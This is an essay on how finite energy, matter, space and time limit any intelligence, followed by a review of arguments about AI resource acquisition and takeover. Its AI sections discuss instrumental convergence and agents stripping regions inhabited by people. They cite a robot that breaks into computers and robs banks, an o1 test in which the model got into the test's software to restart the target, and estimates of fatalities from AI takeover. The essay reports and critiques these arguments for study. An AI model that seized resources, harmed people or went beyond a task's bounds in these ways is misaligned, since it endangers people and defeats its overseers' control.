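# Finite resources as limits on what any intelligence can do

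## Usable energy, matter, space and time as resources

Every physical undertaking takes energy, matter, space and time. All of these are finite, at least within any region that people or machines could reach, and whatever one undertaking uses is usually unavailable to others. Writers on the long-run future have argued from these facts that ambitious goals, however different, compete for the same resources, and that physics limits how far any intelligence could transform the world. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of how large and fast a computer could become, Sandberg (1999) wrote that the laws of physics constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". Both claims rely on a few concepts from thermodynamics and economics.

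### Why usable energy runs out

Kettles, muscles and power stations move energy and change its form without changing the total amount in the world. Usable energy, which physicists call free energy, does run short. It is the part of a store of energy that can still do work, such as lifting a weight or charging a battery.

Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, give the standard formula for free energy, F = U − TS, where U is a system's total energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, which measures how many ways the energy could be spread over atoms and light. They liken U to money in the bank and TS to the fee for withdrawing it. In a system that nothing enters or leaves, every real process raises the entropy, so TS rises while U stays the same, and less of the energy is usable.

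Earth escapes this fate because it is not closed. It radiates almost exactly as much energy to space as it absorbs from the Sun, but the outgoing energy is much less usable. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,760 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), while Earth radiates at an effective 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The average energy of a photon, the unit in which light travels, is proportional to the temperature of its source, so Earth must emit more photons than it absorbs to shed the same energy. Lineweaver and Egan count about twenty outgoing infrared photons for each visible photon that arrives; *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020) gives 22, which is closer to the actual ratio of the temperatures. Entropy is proportional to the number of photons, so Earth exports about twenty times the entropy it takes in, and this difference sustains winds, forests and cities.

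According to Lineweaver and Egan, sunlight can do work equal to at most 1 − 255/5,760, or about 95%, of the energy absorbed. A typical solar panel manages about 20%. Plants on land store about 0.6%, and up to 3% in humid regions, according to Kleidon (2022), *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* The rest becomes heat without doing useful work. Usable energy is lost whether or not anyone uses it, as when sunlight hits bare rock and degrades to infrared in one step.

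Whether a resource is a stock or a flow also matters. Coal is a stock, so a tonne burnt this year leaves one tonne fewer for next year. Sunlight is a flow. Using it today takes nothing from tomorrow's supply, but sunlight that isn't captured when it arrives can't be recovered later.

### Rival and fungible resources

Economists call a resource rival when using it for one purpose prevents using it for another at the same time. Sunlight is rival in this sense. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) points out that a joule an alga uses to make plastic cannot also feed a tree or charge a phone. Designs are not rival, because any number of factories can use the same one at once. The economist Paul Romer gives the examples of a chip design, a chemical process and a metallurgical formula. The first copy is expensive, but later copies cost close to nothing.

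Fungibility is distinct from rivalry. A resource is fungible when its units can replace one another, or when people can convert it into something else without too much effort or loss. A patch of ground with good soil and a river beside it is rival, since a field and a car park cannot both occupy it, but it is barely fungible, because a hectare of desert cannot replace it. A joule of electricity is both rival and fungible, since any other joule of electricity would do as well, and it can power a pump, a furnace or a computer.

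Agents with unrelated goals can compete for a resource when it is useful to both and one's use leaves less for the other. A poet and a steelmaker may bid for the same electricity, though they have no reason to want the same land and can share a dictionary without limiting each other's use.

### What can stand in for what

Usable energy can substitute for many other resources, including fresh water. Evaporating a litre of seawater, as the natural water cycle does, takes about 2.5 million joules. Kleidon estimates that forcing the same litre through a membrane takes about 4,000 joules. That is close to the theoretical minimum, and working plants need perhaps three times as much, but a well-designed plant can still replace a river as a source of fresh water using a modest amount of electricity. Matter in general is somewhat similar. Phosphorus that washes off a field into the sea is not destroyed,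 and the main obstacle to reusing it is the energy needed to gather it up again.

Energy can substitute for matter only up to a point. Shortages of raw materials limit the growth of most plants. Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist whom Lineweaver and Egan quote, thought instead that living things do not struggle for raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant. Clamons lists water, nitrogen, phosphorus and, in the ocean, iron as what holds growth back while light goes unused. Kleidon traces the low efficiency of land plants to the same kind of shortage. The first step of photosynthesis captures 76 to 94% of the energy in the light it uses, but a leaf must then take carbon dioxide from the air, and it loses about a kilogram of water for every two grams of carbon it gains. More sunlight would not help a plant that is short of water. Energy also cannot replace all matter,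 because the equipment that captures it, such as a solar panel, is itself made of matter.

Energy and equipment can also replace space. In *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (2021), Leger, Matassa and colleagues compared a hectare of soybeans with a hectare of solar panels powering vats of bacteria, which grow on hydrogen and on carbon dioxide from the air. They calculated that the soybeans would supply enough protein for about 40 people and the bacteria enough for more than 500. The calculation omits the energy needed to build the panels and vats, so the true saving in land is smaller, though probably still large given the twelvefold gap. Some space is still needed to collect sunlight and get rid of heat.

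Time is the hardest of the four to replace, because nobody can store or borrow it. More energy and more workers shorten many jobs, but only until each step has to wait for the one before it. The speed of light sets a further limit, since no signal can travel faster. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross Earth's diameter, and in that time an ordinary three-gigahertz processor runs through about 130 million cycles. Sandberg describes the resulting trade-off in designing very large computers, where spreading the parts out makes them easier to cool but lengthens the delays between them. Making the parts faster increases the number of operations they could have done during each delay.

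Extra time can easily make up for less equipment. A small solar panel can collect as much energy as a large one if it runs for longer and its batteries can store the energy. On the largest scales, however, waiting permanently reduces what can be reached. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, under the standard model of cosmology, the region that anything leaving Earth could affect is constantly shrinking, and no later effort can recover the part lost during a delay.

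### One kilowatt, two uses

The opportunity cost of spending a resource is the value of the best alternative use that the spender gives up. For example, suppose a plot of land receives one kilowatt of sunlight, averaged over day, night and the seasons. At the global mean of 165 watts per square metre that Kleidon uses, the plot covers about six square metres.

The plot would produce about 16,000 kilocalories a year if planted with maize at the world-average yield in Leger and colleagues' data, 2,640 kilocalories per square metre. That would feed an adult who eats 2,500 a day for a little over six days. Leger and colleagues also found that the typical large solar farm, among 628 they examined, converts only about 5% of the light falling on its land, because of gaps between the rows, dirt and electrical losses. At that rate, solar panels on the same plot would yield about 50 watts, enough to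 keep a laptop running all year.

If the owner gives a share *s* of the plot to panels, the year's output is

- food: 16,000 × (1 − *s*) kilocalories
- computing: 50 × *s* watts

Splitting the sunlight evenly between maize and computing gives 8,000 kilocalories of maize a year and 25 watts of continuous computing. Because both use the same sunlight, each additional watt of continuous computing means 320 fewer kilocalories of maize a year, whatever the split.

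That rate depends on what else the owner could do. Suppose the electricity could go to Leger and colleagues' bacteria instead. Of the 50 watts, about 33 would go to splitting water, and the rest would run the supporting equipment. The hydrogen would carry about 23 watts of energy, the bacteria would keep 7 or so, and about 4 would remain once the process had discarded everything except protein. This looks like a miserable return, and it is still about twice what the maize stored. The laptop now costs its owner some twelve days' food a year where it used to cost six, although nothing about the laptop has changed. (In money the comparison may well come out differently. The team estimated $4 to $5 per kilogram of bacterial protein, against about $1 for protein from soybean meal. Sunlight is one cost among several.)

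### When one unit serves two ends

Energy used for one purpose can sometimes serve a second. A laptop drawing 50 watts turns practically all of it into heat, so in a cold room with an electric heater, the heater can supply 50 watts less and the computing requires no extra electricity. If the house has a heat pump, which typically delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, the laptop saves only about 17 watts, and when the room needs no heating it saves nothing. The electricity has to run the processor before it warms the room, because lukewarm air can't power a processor. Reuse of this kind could go much further than it does, since two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). But even finding a use for all of that heat would be a one-time gain that tripled the useful total.

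Joint products are a second kind of exception, such as the wool and mutton a shepherd gets from the same grass. Parlevliet and Moheimani (2014), in *Efficient conversion of solar energy to biomass and electricity*, propose using the same sunlight to grow algae and generate electricity, since some algae need only part of the spectrum and solar cells can take the rest. Farmers already do something similar when they put solar panels above crops, many of which grow better with some shade, as Clamons notes. These arrangements work because one use leaves some of the light unused. Each photon still serves only one use, and once no light is left over, adding panels takes light the crop could have used.

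Information is the largest exception to this rivalry. A membrane design that cuts the cost of fresh water several-hundredfold can go to every coastal town in the world without any town having less of it. The design lowers the electricity needed per litre, possibly by a great deal, but the electricity one town still uses is unavailable to the others. Each running copy of a program likewise needs power and a machine of its own. The Landauer limit sets a physical minimum on the heat released for each bit of information a computation erases.

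### Satiable and linear goals

How hard people compete for a rival resource depends on what more of it would do for them. Call the amount of resources *r*, and let *u* measure how far a goal has been met. A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources almost fully meets. A simple curve for it is

*u* = 1 − e^(−*r*/*k*)

where *k* sets the scale. At *r* = *k* the goal is 63% met, at 5*k* it is over 99% met, and everything beyond that, up to and including a galaxy, is worth less than the last 1%. A linear goal gains equally from every further unit:

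*u* = *r*/*k*

Here going from 5*k* to 10*k* doubles the achievement, and so does going from a billion *k* to two billion.

Eating is a satiable goal. Growing an adult's food for a year as maize, at the yields above, takes about 57 kilowatts of sunlight, and a second 57 kilowatts would add only variety and surplus food. Playing as many computer chess games as possible is a linear goal, since the thousandth laptop plays as many games as the first. Many goals lie in between. If satisfaction grows logarithmically with resources, for instance, each doubling of resources adds the same amount, so satisfaction can always increase, but each equal increase takes more resources than the last. Small changes in a goal can also move it from one class to the other. For example, wanting a library with every book one could read in a lifetime is satiable, but changing the goal to owning as many books as possible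 makes it linear.

### The ladder of power

Energy supplies are easiest to compare as power, the rate at which energy flows. The Energy Institute reports that the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), up 1.7% from 2024. That is an average of about 19 trillion watts.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,366 watts, the value Lineweaver and Egan use. Multiplying this value by the area of Earth's disk gives the total sunlight that strikes the planet, and multiplying it by the area of a sphere around the Sun with a radius of 150 million kilometres gives the Sun's total output.

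| | Power (watts) | Multiple of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | |
| Energy captured by plants on land (Kleidon) | 1.5 × 10^14 | 8 |
| Sunlight striking Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1,100 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.2 billion |

About 30% of the sunlight that strikes Earth reflects back to space. After accounting for that loss and the 95% ceiling, Lineweaver and Egan calculate that 1.2 × 10^17 watts of usable energy remain. The margin over human demand is slowly narrowing. *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014) put the sunlight reaching Earth at about 11,000 times human energy use in 2010. On the 2025 figure the ratio is about 9,000, though the two counts of human use may not match exactly.

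The last gap is by far the widest. Only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, and nearly all the rest travels into interstellar space. The output of other stars would be a resource only for someone able to reach them.

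## The view that every ambitious goal competes for the same resources

A chess program, a steelworks and a hospital have almost nothing in common, yet each could do more with a larger supply of electricity. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have generalised from cases like this. They argue that a capable agent with almost any ambitious goal would try to acquire energy, matter and computing power, and would come into conflict with whoever else had a use for them. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

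1. Usable resources are finite.
2. A unit spent on one end is lost to others.
3. A capable agent can convert most units to serve almost any end.
4. The agent gains from having more of them.
5. The agent can take them for less than they are worth to it.

If all five hold, the agent will take resources that others would have used, whatever its goal is and whatever theirs are.

Acquiring a resource leads to conflict when the supply is finite and one party's use of it prevents another's. If either condition were missing, an agent could take as much as it liked without leaving anyone else worse off. The supply only has to be finite within reach at the time, so a village with one power line can run short of electricity tonight however much energy the Sun puts out.

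The argument applies to ambitious goals in general because one resource can be converted into another. An agent that wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach would have a use for farmland if it could build solar farms there and power the counting with their electricity. Without such conversions, it would compete only with the people who used the beach.

An agent has a motive to compete for resources because having more of them would help it achieve its goal. If the goal can be fully satisfied, extra resources soon help less and less, which is why the claim is about ambitious goals.

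The agent would act on that motive only if the resources were worth more to it than what it would use up in getting them. Seawater contains gold, for example, but almost nobody extracts it, because collecting it would cost more than the gold would sell for. Showing that resources would be useful to an agent is therefore not enough to show that it would try to acquire them.

### From a chess robot to open-pit mines

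Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might use up Earth to build supercomputers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) cite this remark in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to show how obvious the argument seems to some people.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. In a March 2008 talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that AIs would want them because having more helps with almost all goals. He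 added that such a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that the robot has a motive to break into computers and rob banks, because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. The paper adds that the robot does better by acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first.

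All this assumes that the robot weighs its options consistently, and Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to do so. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste energy going round in circles, and others can exploit it. But the pressure to become consistent may be weaker than he suggested. Similarly, a clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by leaving those beliefs alone.

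Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a fuller philosophical version of the argument by separating two claims. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent values for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists acquiring resources as one of these intermediate goals, along with surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better and developing better technology.

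Bostrom argued that an AI would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run on, even without the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth. Mature technology could turn time, space, matter and free energy into faster thought, new lives, backup systems or defences, and such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth. Acquiring resources would also become easier. Once someone can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, one successful launch could be enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about a small volume around its home planet would have reason to send the probe, since it could use the resources gained to plan and to guard that volume.

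An impatient agent would not necessarily stop expanding. Suppose it discounts the future exponentially, while its holdings grow only polynomially because nothing travels faster than light. It would then place almost no value today on what a probe might collect 100 million years from now. But it would discount the resources needed to launch that probe 100 million years from now by the same factor, so the comparison between the two would stay roughly the same.

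Bostrom extended the argument even to the goal of making 32 paperclips. An agent that maximises expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it can always use more resources to check. Suppose it starts with a one-in-ten doubt and each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If success counts as 1, the first round adds 0.09 to expected utility, the second 0.009 and the sixth 0.0000009. If checking has no downside, the agent never stops. If each round carries a one-in-a-million risk of wrecking the project, it stops after five. The conclusion that the agent will always seek more resources therefore depends entirely on Bostrom's proviso that acquiring them has no relevant downside for the agent.

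Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would be safe to design an agent that instead accepts any plan that is good enough, because one such plan would be to build a second, powerful agent to do the job.

Bostrom named several cases in which the reasoning weakens. An agent that can't easily gather and convert resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. A latecomer may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. An agent that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic complications that Bostrom admitted nobody fully understands.

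The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. As quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, it says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument is not very compelling if it is only about bodies, because eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than one part in ten trillion of Earth's mass. The resources people live on are larger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that the living matter on a square metre of land holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy, or about ten days' sunlight.

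Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, make the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, answers the objection that software would have no interest in the physical world. Humans did not evolve to like copper or silage, the fermented grass that farmers feed to cattle, but they dig giant mines and make silage because metal and cattle lead to things they do want. Similarly, an AI that cared only about computation would have a use for matter and energy, to build more computers, cool them and launch probes in search of more resources. The analogy is good support for the claim that resources can be converted into whatever an agent wants, but it helps less in judging how much is worth extracting, since mining companies leave most of the copper in Earth's crust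 in the ground.

### When an indifferent agent takes what it finds

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know under what conditions a powerful agent would leave part of the world alone. Their model has four parts:

- The world consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the action and the current state together determine the region's next state.
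- The agent holds a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. No unit can go to two regions at once, and what the agent can do in a region depends on what it has put there.
- Actions can use up resources, give them back or yield new ones, which join the pool.
- The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, *U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. It picks the plan with the highest total.

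The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives the agent the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within one region that returns any resources it borrows and, at some point, yields new ones. If it doesn't need to borrow any, it is a "free lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of making solar panels, which uses energy at first and recovers it later. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because it allows no loss at any step.

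Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i* and has a best plan that takes nothing from it. Suppose also that the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves unused. Adding the lunch doesn't make the plan worse, so at least one best plan takes something from the region. This shows only that the agent might take something, but a further condition guarantees that it will. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get outside region *i* without any resources from it. If the lunch provides enough resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, every best plan takes something from region *i*.

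The same holds for an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ*uᵢ* be the difference, to the agent, between the best and the worst state the region could be in. The agent still takes something if

*U*(best plan elsewhere with the extra resources) > *u* + Δ*uᵢ*

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rightly call these theorems mathematically easy. The results are also weaker than they sound, since an agent that took a single unit of resources and then left would satisfy them. For the case of an agent that takes everything in a region, they consider a more specific world.

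### Three regions of ten bits

In a model called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X marks a spent bit that stays spent. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse.

In a simple example, an agent faces three regions, A, B and C, with ten bits each. Every 1 in A is worth 2 to the agent, every 1 in B is worth 1, and the agent is indifferent to C. All the bits in A and B start at 0, and the agent starts with no energy. People live in C and like its pattern of 0s and 1s as it is.

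If the agent keeps out of C, it can do no better than burn the whole of B and spend the energy on A, which gives it a utility of 20. Burning bits in C lets it spare some of B:

| Bits it burns in C | Bits it burns in B | 1s in A | 1s in B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Every two bits from C are worth 1 to the agent. One replaces a bit the agent would have burnt in B, and the agent uses the other to set that B bit to 1. So it burns all ten bits in C, and the people there lose everything.

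Changing the numbers shows how much depends on the agent's gain, its costs and its concern for C:

- **Nothing to gain.** If the agent is indifferent to B as well, it wants only to fill A with 1s. It can fuel A from B or from C and reaches 20 either way, so nothing in the model tells it which to burn.
- **A higher price.** If the people in C resist, and overcoming them uses up eight of the ten units, the remaining two still raise the agent's utility from 20 to 21, and it goes in. If resistance uses up nine or ten, it gains nothing by going in.
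- **Some concern for C.** If the agent values C as it stands at more than 5, it stays out. Below 5, it burns C despite caring about it.

The harm to C does not depend on how much the agent gains, so the inhabitants lose just as much when it gains 1 as when it gains 5.

For the general case, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as region C has bits, the agent will burn all of C or all but one bit. Even if the agent cares about C because it likes 1s there too, it will end up either setting nearly every remaining 0 to 1 or burning it, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred.

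Such raids are easier in the model than they would be in reality. The agent acts in every region at every step, so time spent in C never delays its work in A. Only the final state counts, so waiting does not hurt its results. It also knows what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real agents fall short of this, and that the model covers other agents only if the agent being modelled can predict the results of dealing with them. They expect a weaker agent to strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how.

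Whether Earth would be worth stripping therefore depends on how much an agent would have to expend to do it, and proponents of this view put the burden of proof on the optimists. They argue that pointing to richer sources of energy in space isn't enough, since an agent could take those and Earth's as well. They accept that the agent would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from force, a possibility that the case for sharing covers at length.

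### Desires drawn at random

If more resources help with almost any goal, then most goals drawn at random should favour acquiring them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined this idea by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown.

Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. The first is that resources would be valuable to Sia if she had them, and the second is that it would be rational for her to seek them. Only the second lets us predict what Sia will do. A billion dollars, for example, might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to seek it, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to earn it.

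A natural answer is that a superintelligence could acquire resources very cheaply. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who professes ignorance of Sia's desires can't know that her costs are low. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources only keeps you waiting. (In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where only the final state counts, she could not have this goal.)

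He then gives every complete history of the world a random number for how much Sia would like it, subject to three conditions. No history has a higher expected number than any other, high and low numbers are equally likely, and learning how much Sia likes one history gives no information about how much she likes another. So for any two courses of action with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either.

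With three or more options, Sia has some weak tendencies, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome is exactly as good or bad as that outcome, while an act with many possible outcomes averages over them and so tends to fall in the middle. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. The spread for an act with four equally likely outcomes is therefore half as wide as for an act with one certain outcome. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of being the best option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

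Sia also leans towards keeping her options open. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times in ten she waits. For a similar reason, she often prefers to keep her present desires, because she expects her later choices to satisfy them better if she still has them.

Gallow finds no comparable tendency towards acquiring resources as such. A preference for having more choices also doesn't imply a preference for safety. He imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. If she plans ahead and sticks to her plans, she will usually play, because playing opens up more choices.

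One reply is that comparing plans in pairs doesn't show what most of the best plans have in common. Suppose an agent can either act at once, which leads to one of 10 outcomes, or gather resources first, which lets it choose among 990 others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, 99% of such agents will gather resources first. Yet any single plan that begins with gathering is no more likely than not to beat any single plan that doesn't. So Bostrom could still be right that agents would tend to gather resources first, even though Gallow is right about pairs of plans.

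The preference for further choices that Gallow describes is this same effect, so he can accept the example's arithmetic. He can still deny that acquiring resources always multiplies choices as the example assumes, or doubt that the effect would outweigh the preference for leaving less to chance.

The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a random desire. Gallow assigns a separate random number to each whole history, so Sia may love a history in which she calculates a trillion digits of pi and hate one in which she builds a power station and calculates the same digits. Bostrom has in mind agents that want the digits and don't mind how they get them. Such an agent values similar histories similarly, and the power station is useful to it. This is a much more natural picture of a goal, but it relies on an assumption about what the agent wants that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply.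 Training might produce such agents if developers reward a system for results. Gallow raises a related possibility, that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a random desire, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument.

### What the extra resources would buy

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In his definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every set of probabilities over final outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. He proves that an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome, is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. The proof excludes only agents that value all outcomes equally.

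If the position lets the agent do better whatever it wants, the probability of choosing it rises to 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work like this. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent has a 60% chance of getting whichever one it picks, with the rest split evenly between the other two. More computing power raises the 60% to 90%. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the upgrade raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.925. It would accept a risk of up to 24% of ending up with the worst outcome in exchange for the upgrade.

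Gallow had warned that definitions of this kind can make the thesis true but trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having, but so are birthday candles you can get without giving anything up. Tarsney answers that his theorems also cover agents that must give something up to gain power. When a position is better in every direction, every agent with any preferences will take some risk to reach it, provided the risk is small enough.

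He acknowledges that nearly every real choice closes some options while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything another does. He says the idea of a resource that is useful for any end is an idealisation. He also tried a looser definition, under which one position is more powerful than another if, once the outcomes are relabelled, its range covers the other's and extends beyond it. Under that definition, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, but sometimes no more likely. He concludes that the thesis may predict little about most agents and more about those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

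Tarsney makes a good case that more resources would be worth something to nearly any agent, if they are all-purpose. He doesn't show that they would be worth what the agent must give up to get them, so Gallow's doubt about pursuing them remains. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who discuss both papers, consider the matter unsettled. They add that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States seek power but don't generally obliterate their rivals, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the people who live in those rival states.

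Gallow ends by asking for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have. Such work could begin with language-model agents, which are programs trained on text that can also carry out tasks with software tools. An experimenter could give an agent a task, leave more money, computing time or access within its reach than the task needs, and vary how much the surplus would help and how hard it is to get. An agent that took the surplus only when it helped would be behaving as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. An agent that took it regardless might only have picked up a habit in training. If a plain instruction to leave the surplus alone stopped the agent, that would fit Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that people can counteract. None of these results would establish what an agent able to overpower its operators would do, because in the experiment the operators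 control how hard the surplus is to get.

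## The view that there is enough to share

Competition for a finite resource does serious harm only when someone ends up with too little. Some writers think people could live alongside far more capable machines. They argue that human needs are a tiny share of what is available, that many goals need only a limited amount, and that machines can gain more by trading than by seizing resources. Critics accept most of the arithmetic but doubt that it would give a powerful agent any reason to take less than it could.

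### The cost of leaving Earth its light

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's distance, *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disk of area π*R*². Its share of the light is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth's radius is 6.37 × 10^6 metres and its distance from the Sun is 1.50 × 10^11 metres, so Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or 45 billionths of 1%. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate collectors that together capture much of the Sun's light, the AI could leave a gap for Earth and give up less than a billionth of the total.

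People could survive on much less than that:

| What people keep | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The energy their bodies use, at 100 watts each | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^−15 |
| Their present energy supply | 1.9 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^−14 |
| Enough sunlight to grow all their food as maize | 4.6 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^−12 |
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^−10 |

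The first figure comes from Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which argues against the idea that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. The figure does not include the energy lost in turning light into food. Growing the food as maize takes nearly 600 times as much power, which is still only about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

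Keeping Earth habitable would take more than sunlight. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), thinks the by-products of very rapid industrial growth are more likely to ruin the planet than a Dyson swarm is. An AI that wanted to avoid this might have to expand more slowly at first, and the delay would put some galaxies out of its reach. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

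Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar figures. It estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, though many people would not count that as survival. None of these estimates comes from a detailed model of how an AI's industry would grow, but even if a billionth were too low by a factor of a million, preserving Earth would still take only a thousandth of those resources.

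### Goals that need only so much

An agent with a satiable goal has little reason to take Earth's share. On the simple curve used earlier, an agent with a scale *k* of one gigawatt is more than 99% satisfied with five gigawatts, and the Sun could supply over 70 million billion such agents. If every powerful AI had a goal like this, the only serious problem would be finding space for them.

Yudkowsky objects that a single agent with larger ambitions could use up the remaining resources. He also thinks developers would keep building AIs until they had such an agent. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he doubts an easygoing system could.

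His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a computer. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model gained access to the software running the test and started a new copy of the target with a command that displayed the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but an AI could be just as persistent and still stop when the task was done. The example is therefore weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources.

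A mixture of goals is a bigger problem for the optimists. Yudkowsky expects training to produce AIs with many unrelated goals, and suspects that at least one of them would always benefit from a little more energy. Suppose an AI has ninety-nine satiable goals and one weak linear goal. It spends its first few units of energy on the satiable goals. After that, more energy barely helps those goals, so the AI spends the rest on the linear one, however little it cares about it.

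Human goals could change in the same way. People who now want comfort and security may take up projects with no natural limit once they have both.

### When trade pays

Trade might protect people even from an agent that always wants more. Suppose a machine using 1 kilowatt can make 100 designs or 100 tools an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 5 tools. The machine is better at both jobs, but its owner gives up one design for each tool it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in making tools.

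If the owner wants 5 tools an hour and buys them from the person for half a design each, both gain:

| | Owner has | Person has |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 95 designs, 5 tools | 1 design |
| With trade | 97.5 designs, 5 tools | 2.5 designs |

Both would be better off if they traded each tool for between a fifth of a design and a whole one. This would still be true if the machine were a thousand times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up one design for each tool it made.

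But this calculation leaves out the power needed to keep the person alive. Suppose that keeping someone fed, warm and housed takes 10 kilowatts. The same power could run ten more machines, which would make 1,000 tools an hour, while the person makes 5. If the person has to buy that power, the owner of the machines can pay up to 200 times as much for it. If the owner can take the power without paying, the gains from trading with the person are far too small to be a reason to leave it to them.

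In general, let *v* be the value of what a person makes in an hour, *e* the power it takes to support them, and *p* what each kilowatt would earn in its best alternative use, after the cost of any machine it runs. People can live by selling their work only if

*v* ≥ *e* × *p*

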